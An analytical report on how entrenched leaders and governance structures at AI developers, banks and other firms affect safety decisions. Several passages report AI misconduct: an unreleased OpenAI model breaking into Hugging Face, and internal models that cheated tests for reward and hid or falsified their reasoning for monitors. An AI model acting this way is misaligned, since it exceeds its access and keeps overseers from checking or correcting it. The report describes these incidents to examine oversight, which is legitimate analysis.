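Suppose a bank has 100 to lend, of which 95 belongs to insured depositors and 5 to shareholders. Safe loans will bring back 102. Risky loans will bring back either 112 or 86 with equal odds, an average of 99. The table shows who gets what, ignoring interest.

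| | Safe loans | Risky loans, if they succeed | Risky loans, if they fail | Risky loans, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Shareholders receive | 7 | 17 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Taxpayers pay | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

The risky loans are worth 3 less overall, but shareholders expect to gain 1.5 from them because taxpayers expect to lose 4.5. Lenders who could lose their money would normally restrain the bank by charging more for risk, but insured depositors have no need to.

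The bank's manager, however, prefers the safe loans if he owns 1% of the shares and values his job at 1. The risky loans add 0.015 to the value of his shares, but they also give him an even chance of losing the job, an expected loss of 0.5. He may still make the risky loans if shareholders can easily replace him with someone more obliging.

#### The evidence from banks

Laeven and Levine (2008), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, studied almost 300 of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. They traced chains of ownership to see whether each bank had a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes and how large a claim that shareholder had on its profits. Their main measure of risk was how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital, relative to how much those profits usually vary. For example, a bank that typically earns 1% of its assets and has capital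 equal to 7% of them would lose all its capital if earnings fell by 8 points. That is eight times the usual variation if earnings vary by 1 point from year to year, but only four times if they vary by 2 points, which puts the bank much closer to failure.

Banks were riskier when a large owner had a substantial claim on the profits. The link was weaker in countries whose laws protect small shareholders, perhaps because shareholders there need no dominant owner to get their way. Regulation also worked differently depending on who was in charge:

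- Deposit insurance went with more risk only at banks that had a powerful owner.
- Stricter capital rules went with less risk at banks without a large owner, and with more risk at banks where an owner was powerful enough to make up for the lost profits by taking bigger gambles.

Laeven and Levine recorded ownership in 2001 but measured risk over the previous five years, so risky banks could have attracted large owners. They got similar results from a smaller sample with later data on risk. When other researchers added small banks, they found the link between ownership and risk only among large banks. That fits the theory reasonably well, since governments are more likely to rescue large banks, but it also means the finding may not apply to banks in general.

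Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared large banks around the world and found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. These banks had been no less risky beforehand. Ferreira and co-authors measured how hard it was in 2003 for shareholders to remove each US bank's managers, given the bank's charter, bylaws and state law. Banks whose managers were harder to remove were less likely to need a government rescue in 2008 and 2009. Anginer and co-authors (2018) found that shareholder-friendly governance was associated with more risk, both to the bank itself and to the financial system, especially at large banks and in countries with generous safety nets for banks.

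The three studies measure governance in different ways and reach similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is harder to rule out, because cautious bankers may prefer to work at banks where shareholders cannot pressure them. Rescues are also an imperfect measure of failure. The US government gave money to some healthy banks, and managers insulated from shareholders may have found it easier to refuse money that came with limits on executives' pay. Beltratti and Stulz's result could partly reflect bad luck, if shareholder-friendly boards had chosen risks that looked sensible in 2006.

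Still, selection alone can't easily explain why the link between shareholder influence and risk depended on safety nets. The link was strongest where taxpayers would cover the most losses, which is where shareholders had the most to gain from risk. This is the best evidence that insulating managers from investors can protect outsiders.

Insulation may not work as well at an AI developer. When a bank fails, its managers usually lose their jobs and taxpayers lose money, so a manager who protects his own job also protects taxpayers. An AI developer can harm outsiders without coming close to failing. Insulated bank managers also still answered to supervisors, who inspect a bank's books and can order its managers removed.

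### Injuries at companies that only just meet forecasts

Workplace injuries are a closer parallel to unsafe products than bank losses, which are financial. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, used records from the federal safety regulator to compare injury rates at US workplaces. Injury and illness rates were higher at companies whose profits exactly met or just beat stock market analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably.

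Managers who are slightly short of a forecast can make up the difference by asking workers to do more or by cutting spending that will not be missed until later, such as maintenance or training. Caskey and Ozel found signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at the companies with more injuries. The pattern was stronger where weak unions left workers less able to object, and where insurance premiums depended less on injury claims, so that the company paid less for the harm.

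Caskey and Ozel did not measure how secure the managers were. A busy quarter may explain the injuries at companies that only just meet their forecasts, although it is not obvious why that explanation would be more likely where unions are weak and insurance is cheap. The study also concerns harm to workers, who have a relationship with the company and, unlike the public, can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. But it links pressure from the stock market to physical harm, which the research on takeovers does not.

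Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and now Anthropic have to report to the stock market every quarter. A safety test that delays a launch from the last week of a quarter to the first week of the next could cause a company to miss its forecast. Zuckerberg could miss a forecast without risking his job, because his votes protect him from dismissal. But he would still lose money if his shares fell, so whether he would accept the delay depends on him.

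### Why some secure leaders play safe and others don't

Hired managers became more cautious when takeover laws protected them, while founders, who are often harder to remove, run more volatile companies. This is probably because founders have more to gain from taking risks. A hired manager with a small stake gains little from a big success, so job security lets him avoid risk and difficult decisions. A founder can gain a fortune and often cares about the company's purpose as well. Founders may also have been more willing to take risks from the start, since starting a company is itself a large gamble.

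A large stake could make a leader either more or less willing to take risks. Gormley and Matsa found that it was protected managers with larger stakes who bought steady businesses, and the families studied by Bauguess and his co-authors took more risk only after selling some shares. Both findings suggest that people become cautious when most of their wealth is in one company. Founders of the largest AI developers are so rich that they could lose most of their shares and still live as they please, and those with supervoting shares can sell without giving up control. Adams and colleagues found that founders' companies were more volatile even after adjusting for the size of the stake.

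The next step is to separate losses to shareholders from losses to everyone else. The table compares the main findings.

| Who had more power or security | What happened to risk | Who bore the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Hired managers whom takeover laws protected | Share prices became steadier | Mostly shareholders |
| Founders who were still chief executive | Share prices were more volatile, and the company invested more | Mostly shareholders |
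| Families who sold shares but kept control | Earnings rose to normal volatility | Mostly shareholders |
| Large owners of banks | Banks came closer to failure | Shareholders, lenders and taxpayers |
| Bank managers whom shareholders could not easily remove | Fewer government rescues | Taxpayers |

In the first three rows, a change in risk mostly moves money between investors, and a cautious manager may be serving them badly. In the last two, less risk for the company also meant less risk for the public, but both rows are about banks, where the two kinds of risk are unusually closely linked.

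In the bank studies, insulation seemed to help when it freed a hired manager from owners who wanted more risk, which it would not do for a founder who is the dominant owner. Musk, who controls and runs SpaceX, has the incentives of the large shareholders in Laeven and Levine's study and also makes the decisions that a reluctant manager might have resisted.

Dario Amodei is closer to the insulated bank manager, because his stake is small and he is protected from outside investors. But even 2% of Anthropic is an enormous fortune. His pledge to give most of it away reduces what he personally stands to gain from a risky release, though he may care just as much about what the money would do for the causes he supports.

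## Safety decisions at AI developers under different controllers

Research on manufacturers and banks is only indirect evidence of how entrenched leaders behave at AI developers. More direct evidence comes from comparing the developers themselves, first by outside experts' ratings of their safety practices and then by what they did in particular cases.

### Safety ratings beside who holds control

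The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected material on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in six areas, deciding individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and received a C, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

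| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for governance | Grade for safety framework | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B- | A trust that elects most directors, and seven founders |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | C | Page and Brin, through a hired chief executive |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | Zuckerberg |
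| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | Musk |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | Liang |

The other three companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.33.

The three developers whose chief executives do not control the votes ranked first, second and third on safety. The three run by someone who does ranked fourth, seventh and eighth. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so this pattern would appear by chance one time in 20 even if control had nothing to do with safety. Even that overstates the evidence, because anyone who already knows the scores can easily find a grouping that fits them.

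### Why the ranking cannot settle the question

One of the six areas is governance, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection, so a developer with a mission guardian may gain marks for having one. This does not explain the pattern, because the six developers stay in the same order when only the grades in the other five areas are averaged.

A bigger problem is that the ratings depend partly on openness. One indicator is whether a company returned the questionnaire, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A developer that tested its models carefully but told nobody would score badly. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because they don't have to publish much.

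The founders' attitudes may also explain both the ratings and the rules. Anthropic's founders created a trust because they worried about dangerous AI, and even without it they would probably have spent more on safety than Meta. Separating the effect of the rules from that of the founders' attitudes would require studying a developer whose controller changed while its people stayed the same.

The closest case to that test is a company whose rating changed while its controller stayed the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two latest editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg's and Musk's control was as secure at the end as at the beginning, so something else changed their companies' ratings.

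Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are controlled in different ways, but all have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in place. Competition is a more likely cause than leaders' fear of dismissal, because it affects secure and insecure leaders alike, and Meta's other shareholders could not have dismissed Zuckerberg for keeping its pledge.

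### OpenAI's terms for departing staff

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance research, refused to sign, and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

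Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them.

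OpenAI's exit terms were a form of information control because they made it financially risky for former employees to speak. Former employees are among the few people who know how a developer handles safety and no longer depend on it for a salary. The terms would have made it harder for the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 to learn from them.

Anthropic had a milder version, which did not involve shares people had already earned. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company, and said Anthropic would not enforce those promises. This shows that a company founded out of concern for safety can still put such clauses in its standard paperwork.

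### Safety staff who left

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in the same week as Ilya Sutskever, two days before Piper's first report. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. It dissolved the team within days of his resignation. In reply, Altman agreed that there was much more to do.

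Resignations are hard to interpret. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor, and Sutskever founded his own company. Researchers with several good offers can leave over fairly small disagreements, and those who stay may be more worried and hoping to change things from inside.

A researcher, Coxon, also resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported his statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague had publicly agreed. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate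 behind one bill. He left even though Anthropic's trust had earned it the best governance grade of any developer.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

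OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. The company described a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The three said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026).

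They gave their fullest account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each case was different:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. He wrote on social media that OpenAI had told him, but not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.
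- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, which the department failed to do, and that she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. He said that directors and top executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

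They also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. They mentioned rumours about a board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

OpenAI may have had good reasons. People investigating a break-in handle information that attackers want, and a company that cannot trust its staff with secrets will share fewer of them with auditors. But nobody outside can check, because OpenAI has published no specifics and the three can only describe what they were told. Records could easily settle parts of the dispute, such as whether the IT department received Wang's request.

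There is no public evidence that Altman ordered the dismissals, and Korbak said the head of safety told him he was dismissed. A company with an easily removable chief executive might have done the same. The dismissals are still likely to affect what OpenAI's directors hear. Staff who see colleagues dismissed without a public explanation after working closely with directors and auditors may decide to work less closely with either group. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

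### How staff made Greg Brockman back down

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that the group had taken in $75.8 million by the end of June. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that backs candidates who want stricter safety rules.

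Staff also pressed OpenAI to explain its connection to the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* includes an employee's account of a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which stated that the company had never given money to a super PAC and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Transformer found that one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

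Lovely's October report, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages. The dispute began when Jason Kwon, now the chief strategy officer, showed staff the statement before OpenAI published it.

As in November 2023, the staff had power in this dispute because OpenAI depended on people who could easily work elsewhere. Boards can't count on that power, which protected a leader in 2023 and restrained one in 2026, because its use depends on what the staff want and know. This dispute was also about politics, and Brockman was still president when Lovely's report appeared. In a dispute over a model's release, researchers would have to weigh their concerns against the value of their own shares.

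### Anthropic's pause pledge and a restricted model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous. Early versions committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping training would not help anyone if others carried on. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

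Kaplan reasonably argues that if the most careful developer stops, it will have less influence over rules and research, and less careful developers will build the most advanced models. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and most of that harm comes from competitors who do not pause. A pledge that lapses when competitors continue therefore commits the company to very little.

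The policy's earlier versions required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So Anthropic's structure, which the Index graded highest of any developer's, did not prevent the change. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed with Kaplan or objected without effect.

That spring, Anthropic made a decision in the other direction. It kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The trustees reportedly helped limit the release. Insulation from investors should make such decisions easier, since holding back a finished model costs revenue. But this case is only weak evidence that the trust made a difference, because management may have wanted the same thing. A release that management favoured and the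 trustees stopped would be much stronger evidence.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are examples of developers that make safety decisions under leaders whom nobody can outvote. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to those documents, Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual conversations. Meta said the state had chosen its documents selectively.

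In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began using xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. A source told CNN that Musk had earlier complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. xAI first limited the feature to paying users. In mid-January, while regulators in several countries were investigating, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The Index's reviewers later gave xAI an F for current harms and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

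If these accounts are right, both leaders personally favoured looser limits, and no director could insist on tighter ones. However, companies whose leaders can be removed have also been accused of serious harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged.

Public exposure ended the practice in these cases. OpenAI dropped its terms for departing staff after Piper's report, Meta changed its rules after questions from Reuters, and xAI acted once regulators were involved. This pattern partly reflects which cases become known, because problems that directors fix quietly rarely reach a newspaper. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee disclosed only under oath that the committee had twice asked for delays. Still, exposure led leaders to act even when they had nothing to fear from a vote, though it requires an insider who is willing to talk.

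### Doubts about models that nobody outside has seen

By November 2026, much of the worry was about models the companies had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to control in tests. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating for the reward. The most advanced also hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

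Some staff thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and those with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

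Mills's sources were anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree. Similar complaints came from both companies, the two with mission guardians. Either the guardians have not reassured the people closest to the models, or staff at other developers are just as worried but less willing to talk.

Keeping a model internal would also weaken some existing checks. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The Index's reviewers asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely, rather than afterwards. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

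### Safety staff who report to the board

The simplest remedy for information control is to let safety staff report to directors without going through the chief executive. Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large US bank to report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI developer could go further and let a committee of directors appoint the head of safety, approve any dismissal, and meet with the head of safety without management present.

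OpenAI's safety committee provides a partial check on its executives, but Altman can override the internal group that reviews each model, and the Index's reviewers want that power removed. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a model independently of the executives.

A direct channel could have changed several of these cases. In 2023, directors would have had the safety panel's own records instead of relying on what Altman told them. In 2026, the three safety staff wrote to the committee a week after they lost their jobs. If the committee had been required to approve the dismissals, it would have heard both sides first.

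It would have helped less in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI left its new monitoring off because it had underestimated the model, and if the safety staff had made the same mistake, their report would have been reassuring.

At Meta and xAI, direct reporting to the board would have changed little. According to the court documents, Zuckerberg received the safety staff's warning and chose not to follow it. Better information helps only a board that can act on it, and directors whom the controlling shareholder can remove mostly can't.

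### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers at advanced AI developers regardless of who controls the board. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

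Two of its provisions bear directly on entrenched leaders. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except that anyone accused in a report does not receive it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

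Whether the act would have protected OpenAI's three researchers would depend largely on whom they told. Sharing information with METR would not have counted as a protected report, because METR is a private organisation and not on the act's list. A complaint to a manager about the company's ability to monitor its models might have counted, if the danger was specific enough. OpenAI would then have to justify the dismissals to a court with evidence, which it has not provided publicly.

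The act would have done less about the 2024 terms. It stops developers from using contracts to block reports to the authorities, but it does not protect public statements, which most of the former employees wanted to make. The harm from Meta's chatbots and Grok's images was serious but not catastrophic as the act defines it, so staff at Meta and xAI would have had to rely on other laws.

A good written policy may also have little effect in practice. The Index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Meta, published a memoir critical of the company in 2025, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that barred her from promoting it.

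### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators such as METR are not the company's employees, so a chief executive cannot fire them. They also have more expertise than most directors. OpenAI earned the Index's highest mark for risk assessment largely because it uses a wide range of evaluators. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep that promise because they feared it would use their case as a reason to limit METR's access.

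The main weakness of outside evaluation is that the developer usually decides whom to invite, what they may see and what they may publish. Evaluators who want to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism, and a developer can replace a blunt evaluator more easily than a chief executive. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but does not require them to use any.

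Evaluators would be harder to influence if someone other than management chose them. OpenAI's safety committee could appoint METR for a fixed term and receive its findings at the same time as Altman. Anthropic's trust could do the same, which would give its trustees technical advice that did not come through the company. An auditor with a fixed term could have continued the Hugging Face investigation whatever happened to its contact inside OpenAI.

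A few hours of outside testing would almost certainly have shown how xAI's Grok image editor would alter photographs of strangers, but Musk could still have launched the editor. Testing restrains a leader with that much control only if the results go to people he does not appoint, such as regulators or the public.

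## Staggered terms, sunsets and divided authority as remedies

Safety reports and outside tests help only if someone has the power to act on them. Three changes to a company's structure can supply that power, and people loosely call all three "staggered authority":

- Directors serve overlapping terms, so nobody can replace the whole board at once.
- Power passes from one holder to another on a schedule, as when a founder's extra votes expire.
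- Different people or bodies hold different powers at the same time, so the chief executive cannot decide everything alone.

### Staggered terms

Suppose all nine directors of a company support its chief executive, and shareholders with 60% of the votes want to remove him. The table shows how many seats those shareholders would control after each annual meeting.

| | All nine seats up every year | Three seats up every year |
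|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 9 | 3 |
| Second meeting | 9 | 6 |
| Third meeting | 9 | 9 |

With yearly elections, their directors could dismiss him on the day of the first meeting, but with staggered terms they would have to wait about another year for a majority. They could act sooner if two of the remaining directors turned against him, because those two and the three new directors would form a majority of five.

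At Airgas, a Pennsylvania company that sold industrial gases, the board reinstated a director whom shareholders had voted out before they could vote again. In September 2010 shareholders elected three directors nominated by a hostile bidder, Air Products, and Peter McCausland, the founder and chief executive, lost his seat. The other directors then added a tenth seat and gave it to him. Once the three new directors had seen the company from the inside, they agreed with their colleagues that the bid was too low, and Air Products gave up in February 2011. The board was probably right about the price, since another buyer agreed in 2015 to pay about twice as much per share.

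*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) measured this protection in hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. The average target stayed independent 61% of the time if it had a staggered board that the bidder could not get around, and 34% of the time otherwise.

#### The effect on company value

Economists disagree about whether this protection costs shareholders money. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that US companies with staggered boards were worth less, relative to their assets, than companies without them. The link was stronger when the rule was in the charter, which shareholders cannot amend on their own, than when it was in the bylaws, which they can. That is what one would expect if hard-to-remove directors cause the loss.

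But a company whose shares are already cheap has more reason to fear a takeover bid, so low value may lead companies to adopt staggered boards. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, followed companies over several decades as they adopted or dropped staggered boards, and found no evidence that adopting one lowered a company's value. Value rose at companies that did a lot of research or relied heavily on relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. They attribute the rise to these groups committing themselves more readily when they expect the directors to stay. Shleifer and Vishny described the same kind of trust as a source of entrenchment.

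In 1990 BTR, a British conglomerate, bid for Norton, a Massachusetts maker of abrasives. The state soon imposed staggered boards on all public companies incorporated there unless their directors opted out, which let researchers study companies that had not chosen their board structure. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) found that these companies became more valuable on average than similar companies elsewhere, invested more and produced more patents. The gains were largest at innovative companies. However, the result rests on one state and one date, so anything else that favoured Massachusetts companies in the 1990s could explain part of it.

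Cohen and Wang (2013) found the opposite when they studied the Airgas dispute. A Delaware judge allowed a bylaw that would have moved Airgas's next annual meeting months earlier. The ruling weakened every staggered board in the state until a higher court reversed it weeks later. Share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards were harmful. Amihud and Stoyanov (2017) then showed that the result disappeared without a few very small companies in the sample.

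*Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) retested the main claims on both sides and found neither robust. It concluded that a staggered board has no significant effect on company value on average, because it helps some companies and hurts others. That is the most plausible reading of the evidence. The research-heavy companies that seem to benefit are the ones most like AI developers, but all of these studies measured the benefit to shareholders, not harm to the public.

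#### Who the stagger protects

A staggered board protects whichever directors are in office when a challenge comes, so its effect on safety depends on who chose them. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes, and the company's nine independent directors dismiss him for hiding a test result. If every seat is up for election each year, he can replace them all at the next meeting and return to his job. If only three seats are up, the independent directors keep their majority for another year, which gives his successor time to become established. But if the nine directors are the founder's friends and he has sold most of his shares, the same rule protects them from the other shareholders.

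Meta's charter would produce the second result, since Mark Zuckerberg would have chosen every director by the time the board became staggered.

Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups once the founders' control ends. This looks similar but would probably work differently, because the directors in office on that day will be four chosen by the trust and three elected by the founders. The founders' choices could serve out their terms, but they would be a minority.

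The stagger would also slow outside investors, who would then fill those three seats. They could not win a majority while the trust keeps its share of the board. If the trust lost that share and shareholders came to elect all seven directors, the staggered groups would have three, two and two members, so investors would need two annual meetings to win four seats.

Under Delaware's default rule, directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause, so the charter needs to explicitly preserve the trust's power to replace its own directors without cause during their terms. Otherwise the trust would lose some control over them just as it became the main check on management.

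Staggered terms affect only entrenchment that depends on votes. They can help independent directors outlast an angry founder, but they do nothing about information control, key-person dependence or investor ties. OpenAI's directors left in November 2023 because the staff and Microsoft had made their position untenable. Nobody voted them out, so three-year terms would not have kept them on the board.

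### Sunsets on founders' votes

A sunset can depend on a date, on the size of the founder's stake, or on an event such as the founder's retirement. The case for a sunset is that a founder's judgement is worth most when a company is young.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, compared dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares, from the year each went public. The dual-class companies were worth more at first, but the advantage faded to nothing within six to nine years. Ritter's figures for dual-class technology companies, which look favorable for founders, cover only the first three years after going public.

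Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported a similar pattern in 2018 among about 150 companies. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose insiders had permanent extra votes traded at a discount to those with a sunset. The size of the gap is uncertain because founders who agree to a sunset may run better companies to begin with, and fewer companies remain in the data as the years pass. The average is also a poor guide to any one company, since Google, which went public in 2004, and Meta, which went public in 2012, have both done very well under their founders' control.

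A founder is unlikely to give up his extra votes voluntarily. Suppose he owns 10% of a company that would be worth 100 more if he gave up control. His shares would gain 10. If control is worth 20 to him in status and security, he keeps it, and the other shareholders miss out on a gain of 90. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) makes this argument and proposes that extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Such a rule has to be in place when the company first sells shares to the public, because afterwards the founder can block it, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

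Anthropic's sunset has no set date and would take effect only after five of the seven founders had left. Most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, so their control could last for decades after the average advantage fades.

The headcount rule also changes the founders' bargaining power as the group shrinks. When three are left, two can outvote the third, but the third can end the arrangement for all of them by leaving, which one dissenter among seven could not do. A founder might therefore have the most influence late in the company's life, whether that founder worried about safety or wanted faster releases.

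Sunsets end the entrenchment that supervoting shares create, but a founder who keeps the loyalty of staff and investors may be nearly as hard to remove the day after the extra votes expire. A sunset also hands power to ordinary shareholders, who gave little support to the AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet. For protecting the public, the sunset matters less than having another overseer in place when it takes effect. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no such overseer.

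### Oversight that grows in stages

Anthropic also gave power to its overseer, a trust, in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, the trust could at first choose one of the company's five directors, then two, and then three. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found in the charter that the second seat was due by May 2026 or after $5 billion of fundraising, and the third by May 2027 or after $6 billion, whichever came first in each case. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust.

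This staged arrangement let the founders run the company with few restraints while it was small and accept more oversight as the company became important. It also avoided a fight, because the founders had agreed to the final stage years before it took effect.

The triggers for each stage are the weak point. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the fundraising trigger gave the trust its rights before the scheduled dates. But fundraising is only a rough sign of how dangerous a company's models are, and a cheaper training method could let a company that had raised little build a dangerous model. A developer could instead tie the stages to its own danger levels, so that an independent body gained a majority when a model first reached the highest level. The company would then have a reason to underrate its models, so someone else would have to rate them.

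The trust also has to use its right to appoint directors, and it left one of its seats empty for months in 2026. Even with all four of its directors in place, the trust's appointees would make up only 57% of the seven-member board. Fried and Reiter noted that the charter in force that spring allowed some decisions to require 61% of the directors or the consent of the investors' director.

Transferring board seats to an independent body in stages addresses entrenchment through voting control, but only at the top of the chain of authority. It gives that body the seats it needs to dismiss a leader but does not make the leader easier to replace.

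### A chair who is not the chief executive

The chair sets the board's agenda, decides which documents directors receive and can call them together without management. A chief executive who is also the chair therefore controls the meetings meant to judge him. Goyal and Park (2002), in *Board Leadership Structure and CEO Turnover*, found that chief executives who held both posts were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results.

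In October 2019, under pressure after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chair but kept him as chief executive. It dismissed him in December. Losing the chair may have made him easier to dismiss, although the directors may have just lost confidence in him gradually.

Research on company performance gives little support to separating the chair and chief executive posts as a general rule. Reviews of the many studies find no consistent effect, and companies that split the posts under investor pressure have sometimes done worse. The comparisons are hard to interpret because boards tend to combine the posts for chief executives who have done well.

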